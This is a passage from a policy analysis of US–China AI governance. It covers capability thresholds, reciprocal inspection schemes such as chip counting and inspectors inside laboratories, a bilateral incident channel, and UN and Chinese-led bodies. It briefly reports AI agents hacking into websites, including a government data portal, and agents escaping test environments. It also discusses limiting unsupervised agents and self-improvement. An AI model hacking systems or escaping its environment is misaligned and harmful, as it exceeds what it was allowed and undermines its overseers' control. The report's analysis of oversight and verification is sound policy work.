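That is a threshold, though Gao did not present it as one. It is absolute, meaning it treats all developers alike, and it depends on what a system can do rather than how much compute went into it. If the most advanced models acquire such abilities first, it would also bind the leader first, without any clause about rankings. Followers could advance freely until their own systems approached the threshold. Of the ideas senior Chinese experts have voiced, this is the closest to common ground with the Americans, whose worry about AI that builds its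 own successors overlaps with Gao's about systems that escape their design. Gao endorsed a narrow limit on certain systems but rejected a general slowdown. His reported remarks do not mention compute caps, catch-up allowances or indexed thresholds.

His line would be hard to enforce. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that even the developers of the most advanced systems may not know in advance that a model will exceed its limits. Scher and colleagues settled for FLOP because of the same difficulty. An inspector can count operations before a run begins, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will later rewrite its goals.

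Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected more to the people calling for a slowdown than to rules themselves. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He said AI was an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He compared it to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation, and urged mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report.

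Letting market forces set the pace would rule out all four thresholds, since each would stop a developer that would otherwise have continued. The appeal to evidence leaves more room for limits. After crashes, aviation authorities ground even the largest manufacturers' newest models on the basis of accident reports. A limit that took effect only after agreed evidence of danger would probably bind the leading developer first, and it might be compatible with what Gong said, though he did not propose one.

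## Inspection that applies equally to both sides

Each government would want proof that the other was keeping to whatever threshold negotiators chose. Reciprocal verification gives both the same rights to check, but the burdens can be very different. Most of the world's advanced chips are in the United States, so identical rules for both countries could send most of the inspectors there.

### Who would inspect whom

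*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which China, behind in AI, inspects the United States. In early 2026, an American company working with its government builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that Americans will use the system to push AI far beyond human ability, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a conflict that might turn nuclear, the two governments sign a "mostly one-directional agreement". China checks that American development is moving slowly, and inspectors work mostly in the United States because China has little computing power. In return for agreeing, China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

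Scher and Thiergart offered this as a plausible story, not a forecast, and the date they set for the crisis has passed without one. A real agreement would need more inspectors in China than the story has, because Chinese laboratories are only about half a year behind American ones. But the story shows that inspection doesn't have to mean the United States inspecting China.

To illustrate how the burden would be divided, suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips, with 8 million in the United States, 1 million in China and 1 million elsewhere. Suppose the United States and China also have five leading laboratories each. These are invented numbers. The two governments could write at least three rules that treat both countries alike.

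| Rule | Chinese inspectors in the United States | American inspectors in China |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector for every 10,000 chips | 800 | 100 |
| The same number in each country | 450 | 450 |
| Twenty for each leading laboratory | 100 | 100 |

Under the first rule, the United States receives eight times as many inspectors as China, or about sixteen times as many if the real ratio of computing power is nearer sixteen to one, as 80,000 Hours estimates. China would be watched much more closely under the second rule, even though it looks fairer, because each American inspector would watch only about 2,200 chips and each Chinese inspector about 17,800. The third rule spreads the burden evenly, but inspectors posted to laboratories would not see chips that belong to anyone else.

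Equally thorough inspection would also leave the two governments with unequal confidence. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips and inspectors in both countries can account for 98 per cent of the chips they monitor. They would lose track of 20,000 chips in China, too few for the run, and 160,000 in the United States, enough for three. Chinese inspectors would have to account for about 99.4 per cent of the chips in the United States to bring the number missing below 50,000. China would therefore have grounds to ask for stricter inspection of the United States than it accepts at home.

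American negotiators would reply that these figures cover only the chips a government declares. If China had hidden 50,000 smuggled chips, even a perfect count at the declared sites would miss them. The million chips in other countries raise a similar problem, because Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres. An agreement that counted chips toward the country where they are located would leave that rented power out of China's total.

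### Counting chips

The simplest method is to count chips. Each government declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits. A less intrusive method would send signals between each chip and servers around the world. The response times show roughly how far the chip is from each server without anyone visiting, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

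Under one proposal, inspectors would track chips rather than search for suspicious buildings. A violator could split a training run on 100,000 chips among twenty sites. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Sites that size would be hard to single out, because about 500 data centres worldwide can already draw more than 10 megawatts. Fewer than twenty factories make the chips, so inspectors could count chips more easily there.

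A chip count shows the other government how much computing power a country has and where it is kept, perhaps including at military sites. China would reveal more than the United States, because an honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that buyers had obtained in breach of American export controls, and an audit of its factories would show how many chips it can make for itself. American officials could use the declaration to trace smugglers and the audit to decide where tighter controls would hurt most. Beijing would have good reason to demand that Washington use the findings only to check compliance with the agreement.

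Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Each data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them. If the register accounts for nearly every hour of chip time, too little remains for a forbidden run. But rerunning a job requires the developer's code and data, so it would have to be done in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very difficult.

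They find another method more promising because it exposes no code. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text answers to users, but it could not exchange the far larger amounts of data needed for training across many groups. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the wiring, but they would learn little about the models.

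### Inspectors inside the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Choussat and Khoja (2026) replied a week later, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, that people could do the monitoring now. Many supporters of a slowdown had thought it would have to wait for monitoring technology that no state could defeat. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and call their proposal Whole-Lab Inspection.

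American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so much of the monitoring system already exists. Inspectors could have AI agents search the records and flag possible violations for a person to review.

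With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips. To prevent recursive self-improvement, they would first check whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into stronger AI. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop agents from starting training runs on their own authority. They could also measure a model before and after post-training, and check whether its new training data concerned coding, medicine or something else. A government could then slow progress in dangerous fields without slowing it in harmless ones.

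Whole-Lab Inspection would expose nearly everything a company knows to inspectors employed by a rival government, unless the two sides agreed on a different employer. Choussat and Khoja accept this. They argue that the secrets already leak, because employees change jobs, talk freely and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and because a determined state can bribe staff or hack the company.

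This is only partly convincing. Spies tend to get secrets late and in pieces, while an inspector could legally read the whole archive as the company adds to it. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors learned how many weapons the other side had, which is much less useful to a competitor than the instructions for building them. An inspector who reads training code would learn how to build a better model.

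Equal access would help the trailing country more because it has more to learn. Chinese inspectors could take home the methods that keep American models ahead, so Whole-Lab Inspection might narrow the gap even without a catch-up allowance. That would partly answer the complaint about ranking, but it would also give Congress a strong reason to refuse.

Chinese companies have less to lose from inspection where they already publish their models' weights, but their logs could incriminate them. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the argument in Washington over distillation intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese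 AI firms. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory could find out whether the distillation accusations were true. Unless the agreement kept such findings out of sanctions cases, Chinese companies would in effect be admitting sanctions investigators.

The inspectors might not see all of the laboratory's work either, because some of it may take place on the classified American networks that worried the researchers at Fudan University. By 1 May 2026 eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy their AI on those networks. Choussat and Khoja do not explain whether foreign inspectors would have access to them. An exemption for classified work could apply equally to both countries, but it would favour whichever country did more of its work in secret.

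Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the leading chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records so that inspectors can find projects outside the inspected companies. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips that known projects declare, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips. This would expose the chipmakers' customers to scrutiny, as well as the laboratories.

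Choussat and Khoja think that if either country refused inspection, the other could still slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Chinese officials already object to export controls, and threats of sabotage or cyberattacks would do little to make inspection look like an arrangement between equals. Choussat and Khoja also suggest that the United States could slow its own development first and then offer China a reciprocal audit, which would address the Chinese complaint better.

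### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project know about it even if satellites can't detect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. It suggests offering them anonymous reporting channels, money, and asylum that extends to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

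Inspectors could also interview researchers who have the skills for forbidden work. Scher thinks this group is fairly small, perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide. China and the United States both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

An interview can expose anything the person knows, including things unrelated to the agreement. The host government would worry that foreign inspectors were recruiting spies. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

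Giving both sides the same rights would probably produce unequal results here as well. A Chinese researcher who reported a state project to foreigners could be prosecuted for espionage under a law that China broadened in 2023. An American with a security clearance would also risk prison, but an employee of a private American laboratory would have more lawyers, journalists and courts to turn to. American inspectors might therefore learn less from such reports than Chinese inspectors would. Asylum would help only those who could leave the country, and Beijing would probably see offers of asylum to its best AI researchers as poaching.

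### Checking research as well as training

Limits on training have to extend to research on algorithms, but much of that research uses too few chips for inspectors to notice easily. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

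Large advances appear harder to make in secret. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and some of the most important ones show their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret team could invent a method on a few chips but would need many more to test whether it was useful, and that testing is easier to detect. Making the research illegal would also drive away most people and investors. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

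Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Known laboratories could have to register research plans in advance and let inspectors review papers before publication. Auditors could work on site full-time, as American nuclear regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. For suspected secret sites, he again draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member's territory at short notice. The host has no right to refuse, although no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

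These checks expose the most valuable secrets in a compact form, so a reviewer who reads a research plan can remember its central idea without copying any files. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and documents, and report to human inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. The inspectors would then learn of a violation without seeing how the laboratory's models work.

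Someone would have to supply the screening system, though, and Chinese and American laboratories would object equally strongly to letting the other country's model read all their code. The two governments would also need to know that each laboratory had submitted the right code every time and had not tricked the system into approving it. Until they can build a screening system that both trust, human reviewers will have to see more than either side would like.

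### What Chinese experts have accepted

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, has addressed reciprocity more directly than the other Chinese experts. She published her views on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises three principles that she thinks cooperation must rest on.

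Cai's first principle is reciprocity. She wants the two countries to exchange information on safety incidents, model testing methods, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), deepfake detection and ways to trace where content came from. But China would not accept a passive place in frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that are "defined unilaterally by the US". Her second principle is a bounded scope. Cooperation should concentrate on high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, and security should not become an excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services as threats. Her third principle is openness to the Global South, so that a few technological powers do not form a closed club.

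Cai endorses reciprocal exchange on these conditions, but the newsletter's summary does not mention inspectors. In an exchange, each side chooses what to hand over instead of letting the other side look for itself, as it would in an inspection. Whole-Lab Inspection would meet her first condition if both countries wrote the rules. It would have trouble meeting the second, because inspectors would read nearly everything inside civilian companies. A chip count or a limit on connections between chips is narrower and would fit her conditions better.

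A month later, the five researchers at the same Fudan centre who wrote about Anthropic were more sceptical. They doubted that anyone could verify a pause. Inspectors can look at missile silos, they argued, but companies can train AI covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. They also found no agreed standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out. They wrote that the technology would pass through several generations before negotiators concluded an agreement, and that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers would remain outside it.

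The Fudan researchers' comparison with silos understates how much can be seen. Chips are physical, and frontier training still uses so many that most start-ups and universities could not do it unnoticed. The researchers' doubt about algorithms is harder to dismiss, since Scher's evidence on small experiments supports it. Choussat and Khoja, whose proposal appeared seven weeks after the Fudan analysis, would answer that inspectors inside a laboratory can see its algorithms. The Fudan researchers doubted that verification was feasible for anyone, and did not say whether China should admit inspectors if it were feasible.

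In May, according to the newsletter, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed smaller steps: exchanges on safety testing, joint rehearsals for AI emergencies, and work on common terms. In August she also proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, pre-release tests and incident reporting. She wanted safe places for researchers to meet, because researchers worry that taking part could cause trouble for their employers or make it harder to travel. Interviews by foreign inspectors would add to that worry.

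None of Xiao's proposals gives one country a right to check the other's claims. They could still help prepare for inspections, since inspectors cannot compare two laboratories until both sides measure the same things. She thinks the main obstacles are more political than technical, which is closer to Choussat and Khoja's view than to the Fudan researchers'.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, held outside government, bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries. At their meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called for international funds to support research into safety and verification. They hoped governments could first check developers' claims about tests and safeguards, and perhaps later check each other's claims. The methods they had in mind included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. The Chinese signatories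 included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University.

Prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed verification between states as a goal. They did not agree to American inspectors in Chinese laboratories, and they could not have agreed on behalf of the companies or the government. The participants also asked for methods that protect privacy and security, which suggests using sealed chips and automated checks rather than people who read everything.

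Beijing's clearest demand is for outside audits of American companies, which the state broadcaster called for in a September post. The passages quoted in translation from that post don't offer a matching audit of Chinese companies. All the experts named here are labeled *no statement found* on the question of inspectors inside Chinese laboratories.

### The incident channel

The two governments have announced one reciprocal mechanism, a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It grew out of a dialogue that had already failed once, when the administration changed in Washington. Before that, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

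Analysts disagree somewhat about why. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither delegation came from an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and authority over them.

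Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, and announced a channel for AI incidents after their September summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council described the same two arrangements but used "AI" instead of "SI", and said the next exchange would take place in November. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese text does not use it.

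Neither announcement defines an incident. In the same article, an investor, Stephen Wu, asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, which is close to what Xiao had proposed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

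The channel is reciprocal, but each government decides what to report, and the announcements include no way for the other to verify it. A government reveals little by using the channel, only that something went wrong and perhaps which system was vulnerable. The channel could still prevent a disaster. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have little time to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and a prompt American warning might resolve the question.

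Gong Ke called for a shared definition of AI accidents to help put this channel into practice. The definition would determine which side carries more of the burden, much as the choice between inspecting chips and inspecting laboratories does. If an incident meant an AI agent escaping its test environment, the American side would have reported all the best-known cases of 2026 to Beijing. If it included copying a model without permission, Washington would use the channel mainly to accuse Chinese companies. Both sides could more easily accept a definition based on harm to people or infrastructure, but it would miss the near-accidents that safety engineers learn most from.

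Even a well-defined alert has to reach someone who can understand it and act on it. Asia Society argues that neither government has an office that can do both. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more skill in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot control their release. Beijing has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate frontier risks. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later.

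Xiao had also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent announced a different result, an agreement between the presidents that humans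 should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He did not mention the incident channel in his reported remarks.

By early December nobody had publicly shown that the channel was working. Kanchwala, relaying the South China Morning Post, wrote that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

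## A United Nations body instead of an American-led one

The incident channel includes only two governments, so the other 191 UN members have no say in it. Chinese officials have argued since 2023 that the UN should have a large role in governing AI, and in September 2026 China's state newspapers complained that a few Americans meant to write the rules for everyone. A UN body would answer that complaint, but the bodies that could do the work have very different powers, and the one chosen might not limit AI at all.

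### Who writes, votes and inspects

| Institution | Who writes the rules | Who votes | Who inspects | Power to limit development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council that later admits others | The two governments | At first only the two, each with a veto | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes, caps on training |
| Club of allied states or companies | Its members | Its members | Evaluators its members choose | Over its own members |
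| UN agency modelled on the nuclear one | Member states, by treaty | A board of states, mostly by majority | The agency's own staff | Can check limits that states have accepted |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody; they report and discuss | The General Assembly, on who joins the panel | Nobody | None |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Its member states | Its Council; published summaries give no voting rule | No inspectors reported | None reported |

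The draft treaty that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP proposes a US–China council. The council needs only two signatures to start, but all other countries would be subject to limits they didn't help write.

Amodei's second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree on common standards, would create a club that leaves China out. The United States already leads a group of friendly governments called Pax Silica, which it launched in late 2025. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among the signatories. Pax Silica deals with supply chains rather than limits on models, but it shows which countries would probably join an American-led club on limits. Such a club could bind its members' companies, but it could affect Chinese companies only by denying them chips or access, which Beijing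 already complains about.

People who want a UN agency for AI usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Founded in 1957, it has its own treaty and members but reports to the UN. Its board of 35 states reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The board takes most decisions by simple majority, so no single country can block a finding. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, and China voted against. The agency's own inspectors check that countries keep to limits they have accepted, but the agency cannot impose limits. If a country breaks them, the board can report it to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

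An exact copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail for AI in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The five nuclear-weapon states open only the civil sites they choose to offer for inspection. If the United States and China had the same exemption, an AI agency would inspect every country except those two. China would then be one of the privileged countries, and countries such as India and Brazil would object to the unequal treatment instead. Even without the exemption, the Security Council could not punish either the United States or China, because each would veto a resolution against itself.

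Giving every UN member an equal vote would not help much. The United States and China would have 2 of the 193 votes but most of the computing power the agency was supposed to control, and neither is likely to obey a majority that has so little of it.

An international staff would also expose secrets to more countries. When the IAEA has had to examine nuclear weapon designs, it has relied on specialists from states that already have such weapons. An AI agency would probably do something similar and send American and Chinese specialists to read the most sensitive code. The agency might then employ much the same people who would be inspectors under a bilateral treaty.

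In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created two bodies specifically for AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report, and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss policy. The panel may inform policymakers but not prescribe policy, and its work does not cover military AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect laboratories or order developers to stop. The panel could still support a limit by helping to judge which models are dangerous, because the American and Chinese governments might both trust scientists whom neither had chosen alone.

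### What Beijing has asked for

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and it remains the foundation of the Chinese position. In it, China asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, along with technological monopolies and coercive measures that break up supply chains. It supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. On safety, it calls for testing graded by level of risk and for AI that stays under human control, but it proposes no limit on what anyone may build.

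The second text, a thirteen-point action plan, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but it also asks countries to build power supplies, networks and data centres faster and to help poorer countries use AI (English version in Digital Watch, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). These requests suggest that China does not want a low cap on computing power. A cap that only the largest training runs would reach could be compatible with the plan, since most of the countries the plan is meant to help are far below that level.

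Xi addressed the same conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role" and to form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed overstretching national security and putting one country's security above that of others, which are the terms Beijing usually uses to describe American chip controls.

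Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, reads the speech as a modest shift towards safety now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty with the low cap, cites the speech as an encouraging sign in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The speech does not amount to a limit, since Xi named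 no threshold, inspectors or body that could stop a developer.

"Consensus-based" may be the most important word in the speech for anyone drafting a treaty. If the UN adopts rules only by consensus, no majority can impose a limit on China or the United States, so Beijing risks very little by supporting the UN as the venue.

### China's own organization

Beijing praised the UN while also founding a separate organization. Engadget's *China calls for the creation of a global AI organization* reported that Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game for a few countries and companies". On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the agreement that created WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

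Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: sixteen in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for more than a third of those people. China is also the only member with AI developers close to the frontier.

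WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. One of its declared priorities is to help the UN play a better role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence lent WAICO some of the UN's standing without giving the UN authority over it.

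Under its founding agreement, WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any country may join WAICO, and the Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Besides supporting the UN, WAICO is supposed to build members' AI skills and match countries that need the technology with those that can supply it.

Neither the ministry's account of the agreement nor SESEC's longer summary mentions a limit on AI development, inspections or penalties. The nearest thing is the aim of keeping development "healthy" and "orderly" and moving in a safe direction. A summary could omit a clause on limits, but that would be strange, since nothing else in the agreement would be as newsworthy. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, wrote in mid-August that little was known about how the organization would work.

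Any limit on frontier AI that WAICO adopted would bind Chinese laboratories but none of the leading American ones, the reverse of the problem with an American-led club. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI products. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organizations for governing technology have not done especially well. But she thinks this offer is more attractive than most, because many governments cannot afford the best American models and dislike taking rules from bodies they did not build.

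WAICO also slightly weakens the Chinese case for the UN. In 2023 Beijing spoke of an institution within the UN framework, but the one it has built is outside that framework and near the offices of several Chinese AI companies. *AI Safety in China #23*, by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reports that deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu supported both the UN panel and the Global Dialogue in September 2025 and said that WAICO could complement them. The two roles may be compatible, since WAICO mostly offers training and technology while the UN bodies mostly study and discuss. But if Washington accepted a limit under the UN, Beijing would have to choose where to direct its own effort.

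### What Chinese experts want from the UN

Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has made the clearest case for the UN of any Chinese scientist. At a seminar in Beijing on 15 July 2026, he said that AI safety needs an inclusive and effective central platform, a role the UN is "uniquely positioned to fulfill", the Global Times reported. He added that rich countries are much better prepared for the risks than poorer ones.

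He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had already led a report on what such a platform might do, written by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. China's internet regulator, also its main AI regulator, organizes the conference. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the experts observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety testing of frontier models, and wanted a wider arrangement centred on the UN. Governments would first agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shared testing tools would give early warning across borders. If a catastrophic risk appeared, an international emergency protocol could suspend dangerous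 experiments and halt the deployment of models.

The emergency protocol is the strongest power over AI development that any Chinese-organized body has proposed for a UN-centred system. It also answers the complaint about ranking fairly well, because a halt triggered by danger would apply to whoever creates the danger, often the leading developer, and would not slow a follower whose models were still harmless. But the protocol would not slow ordinary progress, so it offers nothing to people who want the whole frontier to move more slowly. As Concordia AI describes it, the protocol also does not specify who would order the halt.

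An international order to halt would need someone in each country with the legal power to carry it out. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI development or deployment under strict conditions. His proposal concerns Chinese law, not a treaty, but an emergency protocol would depend on a similar power. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, and Zhou says its legal scholars disagree about whether it needs one.

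The report's official setting suggests that regulators tolerate these ideas and perhaps share some of them, but it does not show that the leadership has adopted them. Official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. In the same month, a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control over highly capable AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

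Gong Ke supports both the UN and WAICO. In an interview with Lin and Chen for a Global Times series on Xi's global initiatives, he said that WAICO responded to calls from developing countries and that China firmly backed the UN's central role. His description of WAICO follows Xi's speech almost phrase for phrase, so it is weak evidence of his own view. He also described the first Global Dialogue and the two other UN meetings held in Geneva that week. His list of subjects covered legal frameworks, compatibility between national rules, shared management of security risks and the gap between rich and poor countries, but not a limit on frontier training.

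Cai Cuihong argued in May that AI governance must not become a closed club. Amodei's group of democratic companies would fail that test, and so would a council of the United States and China that never admitted anyone else, even though China would have half the votes. She does not call for a UN agency in the summary of her essay, so she counts as *no statement found* on that question.

A day before Cai's essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published one with nearly the opposite emphasis. CICIR is one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks and works closely with the state on national security. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, CICIR argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. The think tank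 cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing, and warned that loss of control could cause trouble in nuclear, biological, financial and other fields at once.

The positions of Cai and CICIR are compatible if the United States and China lead and other countries have a real say in the result. Cai and CICIR would disagree about a treaty that the two governments settled between themselves before presenting it to other countries.

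A UN role in general has the label *endorsed*. Chinese support for this feature is better documented than for any of the other four design features, and comes from the president, a deputy foreign minister and named scientists. Zeng and his co-authors endorsed giving the UN the power to halt AI in an emergency. A UN body that caps training in normal times has the label *no statement found*.

### A venue without a limit

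If an American president moved Amodei's whole plan to the UN, including chip controls, Chinese negotiators could no longer object that Americans were writing the rules alone. But the rules would still leave China behind, and China could block them.

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in June 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, called for a new international authority under the UN to control all dangerous nuclear work worldwide. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it suspected that a body with a Western majority would keep it from ever building one. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb three years later. Baruch had offered a stronger international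 body than anyone proposes for AI today, but placing it under the UN did not reassure the Soviet Union, because the sequence of steps still favoured the United States.

A UN venue on its own settles only who writes the rules, so it is most useful when combined with another feature. Pairing it with a threshold that stops the leading AI power first would answer two of Beijing's complaints at once.

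### Washington's refusal

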